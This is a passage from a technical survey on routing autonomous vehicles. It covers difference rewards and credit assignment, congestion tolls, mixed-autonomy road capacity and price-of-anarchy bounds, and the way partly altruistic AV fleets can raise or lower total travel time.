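where β is the social weight. At β = 0 the vehicle is selfish, and at β = 1 it is altruistic. If every vehicle on Pigou's roads has weight β, the narrow road fills until (1 + β)x = 1. A weight of 1/2 puts two thirds of the traffic there, and the average trip takes 46.7 minutes. Counting other people's time at half its value thus secures 13.3 of the 15 minutes that full altruism would save, because total travel time changes little close to the optimum.

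Yi and Wei point out that reaching the optimum is guaranteed only if every vehicle's reward counts the delay it causes. If only some rewards do, total travel time can even rise, as a later section discusses.

### Own time, total time and the difference reward

The formula requires the AV to know the slope of each road's travel-time function. The designer can instead base a vehicle's reward on its measured effect on the whole system. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, developed this approach for computer networks in which a learning program at each router decides where to send data packets. In a system they call "factored", a change in an agent's action raises its own reward if and only if it also raises the performance of the whole system.

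A reward based on the vehicle's own travel time fails this test, even though all the vehicles' own times add up to the total. Giving every vehicle the total travel time as its (negative) reward passes trivially. The difference reward passes too. If G is the system's performance, here minus the total travel time, vehicle i receives

Dᵢ = G(all vehicles) − G(all vehicles except i)

The second term does not depend on what vehicle i does, so any change of route by i changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount, which completes the proof. Wolpert and Tumer named this reward "wonderful life utility" after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, because the reward compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed.

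Suppose n drivers use Pigou's roads and x of them take the narrow one, where each needs x/n hours. Together they spend x²/n hours. Without the last of them, they would have spent (x − 1)²/n, so the x-th driver adds

x²/n − (x − 1)²/n = (2x − 1)/n

The xth driver to join the narrow road adds (2x − 1)/n hours to the total travel time, of which x/n is the driver's own trip and (x − 1)/n is the delay to the x − 1 others. A driver on the long road adds 1 hour. Drivers with the difference reward therefore join the narrow road only while (2x − 1)/n is less than 1. With a thousand drivers, the 500th adds 0.999 hours and the 501st would add 1.001, so 500 take the narrow road.

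When computing the second term, the designer removes the vehicle and holds everyone else's route fixed. Wolpert and Tumer see this as a strength because nobody has to predict how the others would have reacted. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that compares the vehicle's action with a default action instead of with its absence. The paper's own reward adds the vehicle's travel time and the delays it causes others, but first passes each delay through a function that flattens out for large values. A ten-minute delay then lowers the reward by less than ten times as much as a one-minute delay, so the reward no longer matches the total exactly.

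### Why a shared total is hard to learn from

The shared total and the difference reward rank a vehicle's routes identically, so a fully informed driver would choose the same route under either. A learning program has to find out which route is best by trying routes and comparing scores. With a shared score, it has difficulty working out how much of the score is due to its own action, which is called the credit assignment problem.

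Suppose a thousand AVs are learning on Pigou's roads and each currently picks the narrow road with probability 0.8. The number on the narrow road then varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about 13 vehicles. One AV compares the two roads under each score:

| Score to minimise | Narrow road compared with long road | Standard deviation of the score on the narrow road |
|---|---|---|
| Own travel time | 12 minutes better | 0.8 minutes |
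| Total time of all vehicles | 36 minutes worse | 455 minutes |
| Time the vehicle adds to the total | 36 minutes worse | 1.5 minutes |

Rewarding an AV for its own travel time gives it a clear signal but favors the wrong road. The shared total favors the right road, but the other vehicles' choices change it so much that the effect of the AV's own choice is hard to detect. Under the shared total, the AV would have to try each road on about 1,280 days for the 36-minute gap to be twice its standard error. With the difference reward, one day on each road is enough. The number of days needed under the shared total grows in proportion to the number of vehicles, so it would be ten times as large with ten thousand AVs.

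More general results agree. According to *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026), a shared reward adds variance that grows with the number of agents, and there is a theoretical limit on how efficiently any algorithm can learn from one. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) gives a theorem that agents sharing a reward become unable to assign credit as their team grows without limit. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer report on agents who each choose a night to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it is not too full. The shared reward eventually led them to the best arrangement, but as the number of agents grew, performance fell much less with the difference reward. Calculating an agent's difference reward also required only the attendance on the night it went. Similarly, an AV would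 need to know about only the roads on its own route.

The noise depends on how the agents learn. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) found that switching from individual to team rewards in the video game Space Invaders made little difference to MAPPO, an algorithm that trains the agents together. But a game with a few players is an easier test than a city full of cars.

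Wolpert and Tumer tested an estimated difference reward on simulated networks of 5 to 18 routers. They compared it with a shortest-path rule that had full and current information about costs, which no real network provides. On Braess's original network with four units of traffic, adding the extra link raised the average cost under the shortest-path rule from 72.0 to 87.4. With the difference reward, the cost rose only from 72.3 to 73.4. However, a version with full information made some of this learner's decisions. When the learner made all its own decisions, it did about as well as the shortest-path rule on Braess's network and worse on a larger one.

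None of the formulas so far count the delay a vehicle causes to traffic that has not yet set out, which happens when it leaves a queue behind it. Wolpert and Tumer also prove that routing that is optimal for the traffic now on the network can be suboptimal over time, so a complete difference reward would have to include those later delays.

### What the authority has to know

A fixed toll depends on an accurate travel-time function. Suppose the authority charges half an hour on Pigou's narrow road, but the road actually takes 1/2 + x/2 hours. The correct toll would be a quarter of an hour, which would reduce the average trip to 52.5 minutes. With the half-hour toll, everybody takes the long road and the average is 60 minutes, the same as with no toll. The same mistake about the slope does less harm with a variable toll. If the authority charges x hours, a third of the drivers use the narrow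 road and the average is 53.3 minutes.

A change in the amount of traffic need not spoil a fixed toll. Let every road have a travel time of the form kxⁿ + b with the same power n, as in the Bureau of Public Roads function. Its marginal cost, including the vehicle's own time, is

(n + 1)kxⁿ + b = (n + 1) · [t(x) − nb/(n + 1)]

A subsidy of nb/(n + 1) on each road, which does not depend on traffic, would therefore make drivers rank routes as a planner does. For Pigou's roads, the subsidy is half an hour on the long road, which has the same effect as a toll of half an hour on the narrow one. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) studies which travel-time functions and networks allow tolls that work for any demand.

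Variable tolls do not require forecasts of demand. *Stability and optimality of multi-scale transportation networks with distributed dynamic tolls* (2018) states that, if all drivers make the same trade-off between time and money, these tolls remain optimal when the network, the trips or the amount of traffic changes. However, they depend on up-to-date data. In the simulations in *Distributed Dynamic Pricing of Multiscale Transportation Networks* (2019), outdated information disturbed variable tolls more than constant ones.

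Variable tolls still require the slope of each travel-time function, but the authority can sometimes infer the toll from delays it observes. For the Bureau of Public Roads function,

x · t′(x) = n · (t(x) − t₀)

so the toll is n times the current delay relative to an empty road. With fourth powers, a road that takes 5 minutes longer than when empty should charge the equivalent of 20 minutes. Delta-tolling uses this idea. Sharon, Levin and colleagues (2017), in *Network-wide Adaptive Tolling for Connected and Automated vehicles*, describe it as a scheme that requires only observed travel times and two tuning parameters. Sharon, Hanna and colleagues (2017), in *Real-time Adaptive Tolling*, report that it raised social welfare by up to 33% in two traffic simulators with very different assumptions. A single multiplier cannot be right for every road if the powers differ, and errors matter: Psarou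 and colleagues cite a finding by Sharon and co-authors that tolls set too low can perform about as well as no tolls.

Adjusting tolls gradually can also work in theory when traffic takes time to respond. *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads* (2021) models random arrivals and tolls that follow the marginal cost, and shows that traffic eventually approaches the social optimum.

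*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, describes a different toll for roads where vehicles lose time only by queueing once the road is at capacity. The toll equals the value of the time lost in the queue, so drivers keep the same routes but pay money instead of waiting. The road authority can find this toll by raising the charge wherever it sees a queue until the queue disappears. This assumes that a road can run exactly at capacity without a queue forming, and that the authority knows how much money drivers' time is worth to them.

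All these tolls treat vehicles as interchangeable. If AVs take up less road space than other cars, even correctly calculated marginal-cost tolls need not produce the optimum, as *The Role of Differentiation in Tolling of Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2021) proves.

### Drivers who value time differently

A toll in dollars deters some people more than others. Suppose 80% of the drivers on Pigou's roads value an hour at $10 and the other 20% value it at $40. The average is $16, so an authority that priced half an hour at the average would charge $8. The first group would then use the narrow road only if it saved them at least 48 minutes, so only a fifth of the traffic would take it. The average trip would last 50.4 minutes instead of 45. The right toll is $5, the value of half an hour to the drivers who are undecided between the roads.

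A single toll per road can always produce the optimal traffic flow when all traffic has the same origin and destination and every driver cares at least a little about money. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003) prove this in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, using a rule that raises the toll on any road with more traffic than at the optimum and lowers it on any road with less. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of tolls unchanged, and any such tolls produce the optimum if the maximum toll is high enough. The proof does not show how to find these tolls, but linear programming can compute them efficiently when there are finitely many driver types and the travel-time functions are convex. *Edge Pricing of Multicommodity Networks for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* extends the existence result to many origins and destinations.

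Under the resulting tolls, drivers who mind paying least get the fastest routes and those who mind most get the slowest, which may mean that people with less money travel for longer. Total travel time does not reflect this difference because it counts everyone's hour equally. A tolling authority also has to know how values of time vary across the population. An AV does not need this information if its reward already counts other people's delay in minutes.

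### When the payments count as a cost

The tolls on Pigou's roads cut average travel time from 60 minutes to 45, but no driver is better off, because all the benefit goes to whoever collects the tolls. Drivers on the narrow road travel for 30 minutes and pay a toll worth another 30 minutes to them, while drivers on the long road still take an hour.

For linear travel-time functions, Cole and colleagues (2005) prove that marginal-cost tolls never lower the sum of travel time and payments when all traffic shares one origin and destination. The toll makes drivers behave as if a road with travel time qx + r took 2qx + r, its marginal cost. Roughgarden and Tardos observed that this marginal cost at half the traffic equals the untolled travel time at full traffic. Adding traffic never lowers the travel time plus toll of an equilibrium trip, so at full traffic the tolled trip costs at least as much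 as the untolled one.

When payments count as part of a driver's cost, other tolls can do better than marginal-cost tolls. In Braess's network with the link, marginal-cost tolls of half an hour on each narrow road cut the travel time from 2 hours to 1.5, but every driver also pays a toll worth half an hour, so the cost remains 2 hours. A toll of half an hour on the link alone keeps everyone off it, so every trip takes 1.5 hours and nobody pays. Cole and colleagues show that with linear functions, the best tolls lower the cost no more than closing the right roads would. With other functions they can lower it far more, although the examples are contrived.

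When travel time rises steeply with traffic, enforcing the optimum takes high tolls. If Pigou's narrow road takes x⁴ hours, the drive takes 12 minutes at the optimum, but the toll is worth 48 minutes. Cole and colleagues prove that if there is any upper limit to how strongly drivers dislike paying, there are networks where the cost including tolls is arbitrarily many times the optimal travel time.

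Returning the toll revenue to drivers changes the result. On Pigou's original roads, half the drivers pay a toll worth half an hour, an average of 15 minutes per driver. Refunding that average to everyone leaves each driver with a net cost of 45 minutes, whichever road they take. Cole and colleagues wrote their 2005 paper for cases where refunds are impractical, or where the "toll" is lost time that nobody can give back. An AV's reward term involves no payment, so the average cost falls to 45 minutes without a refund.

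### Slowing a road on purpose

A coordination mechanism changes a road's travel time instead of charging a toll, for example with a speed limit or a gate that admits a limited number of vehicles. The added delay counts fully toward total travel time, and the designer must choose the mechanism without knowing how much traffic there will be. Even so, *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* gives a mechanism that brings the price of anarchy below 4/3 for parallel roads with linear travel-time functions.

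Increasing travel times cannot make any driver better off if they remain continuous functions of traffic. If traffic shifts at all, some road carries more of it than before and takes at least as long as it did. Because the functions are continuous, all the roads in use take equally long, so every driver's trip takes at least as long as before. A sudden jump in a road's travel time can prevent drivers from equalising the roads. On Pigou's network, for example, a gate that admits no more than half a unit of traffic to the narrow road gives the optimum at any level of demand.

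For any two parallel roads, such a gate lowers the worst-case ratio from 4/3 (about 1.333) to 1.25. A more refined mechanism, which slows the faster road only over a certain range of traffic, lowers it to between 1.191 and 1.192. No deterministic mechanism under which travel times never fall as traffic increases can achieve a lower ratio. For more than two parallel roads, the ratio is guaranteed only to be strictly below 4/3, and the proof does not extend to general networks.

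### Fairness

As the example with a long road of 1.8 hours showed, the system optimum can make some people's trips longer than selfish routing would. More generally, if Pigou's long road takes c hours, with c between 1 and 2, the optimum sends a share 1 − c/2 of the drivers the long way, while selfish drivers would all need 60 minutes on the narrow road:

| Long road (minutes) | Share sent there | Narrow road (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
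|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 30 | 45.0 |
| 72 | 40% | 36 | 50.4 |
| 90 | 25% | 45 | 56.3 |
| 108 | 10% | 54 | 59.4 |

Roughgarden proves a limit to this unfairness. When all traffic has one origin and one destination and the travel-time functions are polynomials of degree d with no negative coefficients, no trip at the optimum takes more than d + 1 times as long as at the user equilibrium. Every route in use at the optimum has the same marginal cost, which is at most d + 1 times the route's travel time. If one trip took more than d + 1 times the equilibrium time, every other trip would also take longer than at the equilibrium, and the pattern could not be optimal. The limit is twice the equilibrium time for linear functions, but five times for polynomials of degree four, which is a weak guarantee.

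One response is to cap the detours, and Roughgarden mentions practitioners who minimise total travel time subject to a limit on how much longer anyone's route may be. In the table, a cap sacrifices little, because the most unfair cases also have the least to gain. A rule against trips more than 25% longer than at the equilibrium would give up savings of 3.8 and 0.6 minutes in the last two rows. With steeper functions, a cap can sacrifice much more. If the narrow road takes x⁴ hours and the long road 2 hours, the optimum cuts the average from 60 minutes to 44 by sending about a fifth of the drivers on a trip twice as long as before, and a 25% limit would prevent that entire saving.

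Refunding marginal-cost tolls equally gives every driver in these examples a net cost equal to the average travel time. In the last row of the table, everyone therefore gains 0.6 minutes, including those who drive for 108 minutes. This depends on everyone valuing time equally. Cole and colleagues point out that refunds must otherwise differ from person to person.

An altruistic reward for AVs raises no revenue, so compensation for their passengers would have to come from somewhere else. People who make the same trip every day could instead take turns on the slower road. Roughgarden describes two copies of Pigou's network in a row, where at the optimum every driver takes one long road and one narrow road and needs 1.5 hours instead of 2. The total times are the same if drivers alternate between the two roads of a single network on successive days. In the example with fourth powers, rotation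 would give every commuter an average of 44 minutes, but about one trip in five would take two hours.

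## Theory of selfish autonomous vehicles that need less road space

The results so far assume that every vehicle on a road slows the others by the same amount. AVs may slow others less than human-driven cars do, because a computer reacts faster than a person and can follow the car in front more closely, so a road can carry more of them. But travel times may not fall if every vehicle still routes selfishly.

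Suppose Pigou's two roads carry twice the original traffic. Half the drivers use the narrow road, which then takes an hour, and the other half spend an hour on the long road. If selfish AVs that need half the space replace all the cars, the narrow road could carry its old traffic in 30 minutes, but vehicles from the long road switch to it until it takes an hour again. All the traffic is now on the narrow road, and every trip still takes an hour. A planner could have used the extra space to cut the best possible average from 52.5 minutes to 45, so the price of anarchy rises from 1.14 to 1.33.

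### How much traffic a mixed road can carry

Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, in *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2021), calculate a road's capacity from the average space a vehicle takes up at normal speed, including the gap in front of it. They consider two kinds of AV: those that keep a short gap behind any vehicle using only their own sensors, and those that keep a short gap only behind another AV, for instance because the two have to exchange data.

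Let α be the AV share on a road, m_H the road's capacity when all vehicles are human-driven, and m_A its capacity when all are AVs. If AVs keep short gaps behind any vehicle, the capacity is

1 / (α/m_A + (1 − α)/m_H)

If AVs need less road space only when they follow another AV, the order of the vehicles matters. When the two types mix at random, the chance that a vehicle and the one in front of it are both AVs is α², so α² replaces α in the formula.

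Pedarsani (2018), in *Control and Management of Urban Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, a report for California's transport department, gives typical figures. Human drivers pass a point about 1.9 seconds apart, or 1,900 vehicles per lane per hour. AVs that communicate with one another might manage 0.8 seconds, or 4,500 vehicles. The two formulas then give these capacities:

| AV share | Short gap behind any vehicle | Short gap only behind another AV |
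|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 20% | 2,150 | 1,940 |
| 50% | 2,670 | 2,220 |
| 80% | 3,530 | 3,010 |
| 100% | 4,500 | 4,500 |

If AVs need another AV in front of them, the first fifth of the fleet adds only about 2% to capacity.

To get travel times, Lazar and colleagues put these capacities into the Bureau of Public Roads function. With h human-driven cars and a AVs on a road, and short gaps behind any vehicle, the function becomes

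t(h, a) = t₀ · (1 + θ · (h/m_H + a/m_A)ⁿ)

If AVs keep short gaps only behind other AVs, the expression in the inner brackets is instead

(h + a)/m_H − (1/m_H − 1/m_A) · a²/(h + a)

Most of the theory uses the simplest case, in which n = 1 and AVs keep short gaps behind any vehicle. Travel time is then r + q · (kh + a), where r and q are constants for the road and k = m_A/m_H is the number of AVs that fit in the space of one human-driven car. Pedarsani's figures put k at about 2.4, and he expects values between 1 and 4.

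### Why the price of anarchy has no limit

When all vehicles are alike and travel times are linear, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3. *The Price of Anarchy for Transportation Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2018) uses a variant of Pigou's network to show that mixed traffic has no such limit.

Suppose 100 human drivers and 900 AVs choose between two roads. The long road always takes an hour. AVs take up no space on the narrow road, so its travel time is proportional to the number of human drivers on it, reaching an hour with all 100. Selfish vehicles all choose the narrow road and spend a total of 1,000 hours. A planner would send the human drivers down the long road, where they still need an hour each, and the AVs down the narrow road, where their travel time would be zero. The total would be 100 hours, so the price of anarchy is 10. In this network, the price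 of anarchy equals one divided by the human share of the traffic, so with 1% human drivers it would be 100.

The human drivers gain nothing by being on the narrow road, yet they delay each AV by an hour. When all vehicles are alike, a planner can only decide how many of them use each road. With two types, a planner can also decide which type uses each road, but selfish drivers have no reason to sort themselves by type.

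Sorting vehicles by road also matters when AVs take up a realistic amount of space rather than none. Let k be 4, with 500 human drivers and 1,000 AVs. The long road again takes an hour. The narrow road takes an hour with everybody on it, and 20 minutes with only the AVs. If all the vehicles route selfishly, they spend 1,500 hours in total. If the human drivers take the long road and the AVs take the narrow one, the human drivers spend 500 hours and the AVs 333, for a total of 833, so the price of anarchy is 1.8.

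### Limits that depend on the difference in space

If k has an upper limit, so does the price of anarchy. For linear functions, Lazar and colleagues proved in 2018 that it is at most 4/(4 − k) when k is below 4. The argument extends the short proof of the 4/3 theorem. Count a road's load as kh + a, so that each vehicle adds between 1 and k units. On a given road, let N be the number of vehicles at equilibrium and L their load, and let N′ and L′ be the same quantities under the optimal routing. Freezing travel times at their equilibrium values overstates the optimal total on that road by q · (L − L′) · N′. Since L′ is at least N′, and L is at most kN,

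(L − L′) · N′ ≤ (L − N′) · N′ ≤ L²/4 ≤ (k/4) · L · N

The selfish total is therefore at most the optimal total plus k/4 of the selfish total, which gives the bound. The bound is again 4/3 at k = 1. At k = 4 the inequality no longer limits the selfish total, so the 2021 paper adds a different argument that gives a bound of 4k/3 for any k, which is the lower of the two when k exceeds 3.

The proofs also cover AVs that need more space than human-driven cars on some roads. Lazar and colleagues think this is plausible on residential streets, where an AV might keep a longer gap to protect pedestrians. Suppose human-driven cars take k times as much space as AVs on one road, and AVs take k times as much space as human-driven cars on another. If each type is on the road where it takes more space than the other, both roads are equally slow and nobody gains by switching roads alone. Swapping the two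 groups would make every trip k times as fast.

| k | Example where AVs always need less space | Example where AVs need more space on one road | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.52 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 2.5 | 1.60 | 2.5 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 4.0 | 5.33 |

If AVs never need more space than human drivers, the true worst case lies between the first example and the limit, but its exact value is unknown for k above 1.

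The guarantee becomes nearly useless for steeper functions. For polynomials of degree n, the general limit is kⁿ times the limit for identical vehicles. With n = 4 and k = 2.5, that is 39 times 2.15, or about 84. The comparison with extra traffic remains more useful. With n = 4 and k = 3, selfish routing takes no more total time than optimal routing of about 2.6 times as much traffic of each type.

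### When replacing cars with AVs slows traffic down

The price of anarchy compares selfish AVs with a perfect planner, but a city may care more about whether selfish AVs improve on the selfish drivers it already has. Mehr and Horowitz (2019), in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State*, prove that total travel time never rises as the AV share grows if all traffic has the same origin and destination and k is the same on every road. An AV then counts as 1/k of a human-driven car everywhere, so replacing cars with AVs affects travel times in the same way as removing some traffic. With a single origin and destination, removing traffic never makes the trip longer.

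Without the condition on k, AVs can increase total travel time by making more use of a harmful shortcut. Mehr and Horowitz use Braess's original network with 6 units of traffic, but give the link so little capacity that few human drivers take it. Total travel time is 504.3, close to the 498 without the link. AVs need less space than human-driven vehicles on the link and the same space everywhere else. If a tenth of the vehicles are AVs and all of them use the link, the total rises to 518.6. If every vehicle is an AV, it reaches 552, as in Braess's original example.

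These totals depend on an extreme difference in the space that vehicles need. They are consistent with an AV needing a fiftieth of the space of a human-driven car on one link, but the capacities printed in the paper imply a half. If the ratio is a half, full automation raises the total by only 1.3%, from 544.8 to 552. In another version of the example, AVs also need about a tenth less space on all the other roads. Full automation then raises the total from 504.3 to about 542 if the ratio on the link is a fiftieth, but lowers it slightly if the ratio is a half. The paradox can therefore occur, but it is small at gap sizes that anyone expects.

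Traffic with several origins and destinations can get worse even if k is the same everywhere. In an example that Mehr and Horowitz adapt from earlier work on traffic paradoxes, people travel from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. Those going from A to C can drive directly or through B. Only the travellers from A to B switch to AVs, which need a quarter of the space.

| Trip | Traffic | Travel time before | Travel time after |
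|---|---|---|---|
| A to B (switch to AVs) | 17 | 18 | 9.5 |
| A to C | 20 | 109 | 104.75 |
| B to C | 90 | 91 | 95.25 |

The AVs free up space on the road from A to B, so more of the traffic from A to C goes through B and slows the road from B to C. Total travel time rises by 1.4%, from 10,676 to 10,829. AV passengers save almost half their travel time, while the largest group, which has no AVs, spends longer travelling. Mehr and Horowitz point out that this could happen if AVs arrive first in a high-income neighbourhood.

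They also show that if k is the same on every road, switching to AVs can raise total travel time by at most a factor of 4/3 for linear functions and 2.15 for fourth powers, the same as the price of anarchy for identical vehicles. *Optimal Tolling for Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2019) derives a bound that is k times higher for linear functions when k differs between roads. It is unclear whether any network comes close to these limits.

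### Tolls that differ by vehicle type

A human-driven car now causes k times as much delay on a road as an AV does, so its marginal-cost toll is k times as high. In the example with 500 human drivers and 1,000 AVs, the tolls on the narrow road are worth 80 minutes for a human driver and 20 for an AV. The AVs stay on it because 20 minutes of driving and 20 minutes of toll add up to less than an hour. The human drivers take the long road.

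In *Pricing Traffic Networks with Mixed Vehicle Autonomy*, Mehr and Horowitz (2019) prove that if k is the same on all roads, fixing such tolls at their values for the optimal traffic pattern makes every equilibrium optimal. For linear functions, *The Role of Differentiation in Tolling of Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* removes the condition on k and allows any network and any number of vehicle types.

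A common toll can produce the optimal travel times and still leave the wrong vehicles on a road. In the example, a toll equivalent to 40 minutes on the narrow road brings its travel time to the optimal 20 minutes. But travel time plus toll is then an hour on either road for everyone, and either 1,000 AVs or 250 human drivers would fill the narrow road to that level. Total travel time is the optimal 833 hours if the AVs take the narrow road, but 1,333 hours if the human drivers do, because everyone else is then on the long road. Even the best common toll cannot guarantee a total below about 1,313 hours on these roads.

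Charging human drivers 41 minutes and AVs 40 solves the problem because the AVs then have a reason to fill the narrow road first. *The Role of Differentiation* proves that an arbitrarily small difference of this kind is enough on parallel roads with linear functions, and suggests that small random gifts to one type of vehicle could provide it. Lazar and colleagues showed in 2019 that in the ideal pattern on such roads, at most one road carries both types, as long as the types need different amounts of space on all but at most one road.

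The loss from using a common toll depends on the network. In an example by Mehr and Horowitz with two destinations and k = 3 on every road, the best common tolls give a total of 195.6, only 1% above the optimum of 193.5. The loss is far greater on the two roads where each type needs more space on a different road. With k = 4 and one unit of each type, the optimal total is 2, but the worst equilibrium totals 8 without tolls and 7.55 with the best common toll. The gap to the optimum grows without limit as k does.

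Tolls that change with current traffic can also leave vehicles on the wrong roads, even if the tolls differ by vehicle type. Sometimes no vehicle gains by switching roads alone, although exchanging the two groups would save time. A variable toll adjusts to this inefficient pattern and can leave it in place. *The Role of Differentiation in Tolling of Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* gives an example in which total travel time is at least k/(2√k − 1) times the optimum, or 4/3 for k = 4. Fixed tolls avoid this problem, but the authority has to know the optimal traffic pattern in advance.

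Tolls that differ by vehicle type could also be unfair, since human drivers would pay more than AV users, who may well be richer. The authority would have to identify each vehicle's type, which raises privacy concerns.

### Which assumptions matter most

All the results depend on the gaps that AVs keep. Pedarsani checked the two capacity formulas in SUMO, a traffic simulator, and they agreed closely with the simulated counts. But the test used a single straight lane and gave the simulated cars the gaps that the formulas assume. It confirms that the formulas average those gaps correctly, but it is no evidence that real AVs will follow at 0.8 seconds or that drivers will choose routes as the theory predicts. The formulas also leave out other ways AVs might help, such as smoothing stop-and-go waves. If AVs actively formed groups, capacity would lie between the values given by the two formulas.

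The travel-time functions also assume steady traffic that never jams. On a jammed road, fewer vehicles get through per hour even though more are on it, so the same flow can occur at a high or a low speed. Lazar and colleagues show that the price of anarchy then has no upper limit, even on a single road where all vehicles are alike. Their bounds are therefore of little use for the worst rush-hour jams. Demand is fixed too, so quicker roads attract no additional trips. If they did, some of the time that AVs save would be lost.

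Work from 2026 has changed the theory's assumptions more than it has tested them. Yi and Wei return to the assumption that AVs take up as much space as other cars, which isolates the effect of the AVs' routing objective. In *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, Wang, He and Li (2026) study lane choice on a stretch of motorway where entering and leaving traffic cross. Their AVs act to reduce everyone's delay, but total delay stays the same over ranges of the AV share and falls only when the share passes certain thresholds.

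## Theory of traffic in which only some vehicles minimise total travel time

Traffic reaches the system optimum if every vehicle is altruistic. In mixed autonomy, a share α of the traffic consists of AVs, which may be altruistic, while human drivers take their own quickest route. On some networks, each additional altruistic vehicle reduces total travel time. On others, human drivers fill the roads that altruistic vehicles vacate, and total travel time can be higher than if every vehicle were selfish. Unless stated otherwise, the models in this section assume that an AV takes up as much road space as any other car.

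### Altruists on Pigou's roads

On Pigou's roads, altruistic AVs take the long road as long as more than half the traffic is on the narrow one, while human drivers all stay on the narrow road. For α up to 1/2, the narrow road carries 1 − α and takes 1 − α hours, so the total travel time is

(1 − α)² + α

At α = 0.4 this is 0.36 + 0.4 = 0.76 hours, close to the optimum of 0.75. Once AVs make up more than half the traffic, the surplus AVs join the narrow road and the total stays at 0.75. The average travel times, in minutes, are:

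| AV share | AVs | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 60 | 60 |
| 10% | 60 | 54 | 54.6 |
| 40% | 60 | 36 | 45.6 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| 75% | 50 | 30 | 45 |
| 100% | 45 | – | 45 |

Making the first 10% of traffic altruistic shortens the average trip by 5.4 minutes, but raising the share from 40% to 50% shortens it by only 0.6 minutes. AV passengers themselves gain nothing until AVs make up more than half of the traffic. At α = 0.4, an AV passenger who could switch the car to selfish routing would cut the trip from 60 minutes to 36.

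### How altruists can make traffic worse

*Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019) gives an example in which the altruists' sacrifice is wasted. The network is Braess's network with the link, plus a separate road from start to finish that always takes 3 hours. It carries 2 units of traffic, and each narrow road takes x hours when x units use it.

If all the traffic is selfish, one unit takes each of Braess's two original routes. Every trip takes 1 + 1 = 2 hours, for a total of 4. The link stays empty because taking both narrow roads would also take 2 hours. This pattern is also the system optimum, so altruists cannot reduce the total.

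An altruist on one of the original routes counts an hour on the narrow road, an hour on the wide road and an hour of delay caused to others on the narrow road, for a total of 3 hours. The separate road also takes 3 hours and delays nobody, so the altruist is willing to take it. When some altruists do, the narrow roads become faster, and selfish drivers on the wide roads switch to the link and both narrow roads until the narrow roads are as slow as before. The selfish drivers still need 2 hours each, but the altruists on the separate road now need 3.

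If *a* units of traffic are altruistic, the total travel time is 4 + *a* hours for *a* up to 1. It peaks at 5 hours when half the traffic is altruistic (*a* = 1). Beyond that, too few selfish drivers remain to refill the narrow roads, so some altruists return to them and the total falls, reaching 4 hours again when everyone is altruistic.

In this version, the altruists are indifferent between staying and leaving, so the original pattern also remains an equilibrium. Increasing the travel time on the wide roads slightly, to 1.125 hours, breaks the tie. Total travel time then rises from 4.5 with no altruists to 5 when half the traffic is altruistic, and no other equilibrium exists.

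### Telling in advance what altruists will do

For a given network, Yi and Wei describe mixed traffic by two conditions that must hold together:

- All routes that human drivers use have the same travel time, and no other route is quicker.
- All routes that AVs use have the same marginal cost, including the vehicle's own travel time, and no other route has a lower one.

They prove that a traffic pattern satisfying both conditions always exists, even with many origins and destinations. The conditions may not determine which vehicles use which roads. On two identical roads, for instance, any mixture of AVs and human drivers satisfies them as long as each road carries half the traffic. But if every road's travel time has the form kxⁿ + b, with k > 0 and the same n for all roads, the total traffic on each road and the total travel time are unique.

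For such functions, Yi and Wei show that altruists do not raise total travel time if no route carries more human drivers than it did when everyone was selfish. This condition fails in Brown and Marden's network because selfish drivers start using the link. The condition always holds on networks made of groups of parallel roads joined end to end, so altruists never raise total travel time there.

Altruists make no difference on a network where every route takes equally long when empty. Marginal cost and travel time then rank the routes identically, so selfish routing is already optimal.

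The condition for harm applies to linear functions and small AV shares, when the first altruists all move to a single, previously unused route. The theorem also has a technical requirement that the routes already in use be independent of each other. The altruists' trips take longer, while human drivers usually save time. If the altruists lose more time than human drivers save, total travel time rises.

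Yi and Wei's own example is a modified Braess network with a direct road from start to finish that takes 18.3 + x, where x is the share of traffic on it. With only selfish drivers, every trip takes 13.89 and nobody uses the direct road. Its marginal cost is 18.3, however, while that of the best route in use is 18.79, so the first altruists take it. If the human drivers stayed where they were, this would lower total travel time. Instead they rearrange themselves, and working through the equations gives the following balance for each of the first altruists:

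| | Change in travel time |
|---|---|
| The altruist | +4.41 |
| All human drivers together | −4.38 |
| Total | +0.03 |

The total keeps rising until α is about 0.05, but only from 13.89 to 13.90, an increase of less than 0.1%. At α = 0.07 it is already below its starting value. Yi and Wei had to choose the direct road's travel time carefully to produce even this small increase. With a more attractive direct road, whose travel time is 11 + 7x, total travel time falls as the AV share grows, except over some ranges where it stays constant.

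### Separate altruists and a central planner

Yi and Wei prove that a single planner routing all the AVs produces the same equilibria as separate altruistic AVs if the planner and the human drivers choose at the same time and travel-time functions are convex, meaning that each extra vehicle slows a road at least as much as the one before. Under these conditions, routing the AVs together does not remove the bad equilibria.

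A planner who chooses the AVs' routes at the same time as human drivers choose theirs takes the human drivers' routes as given. With those routes fixed, total travel time is a convex function of the AVs' routes, so if no single AV can lower it by changing route, no joint change by several AVs can lower it either.

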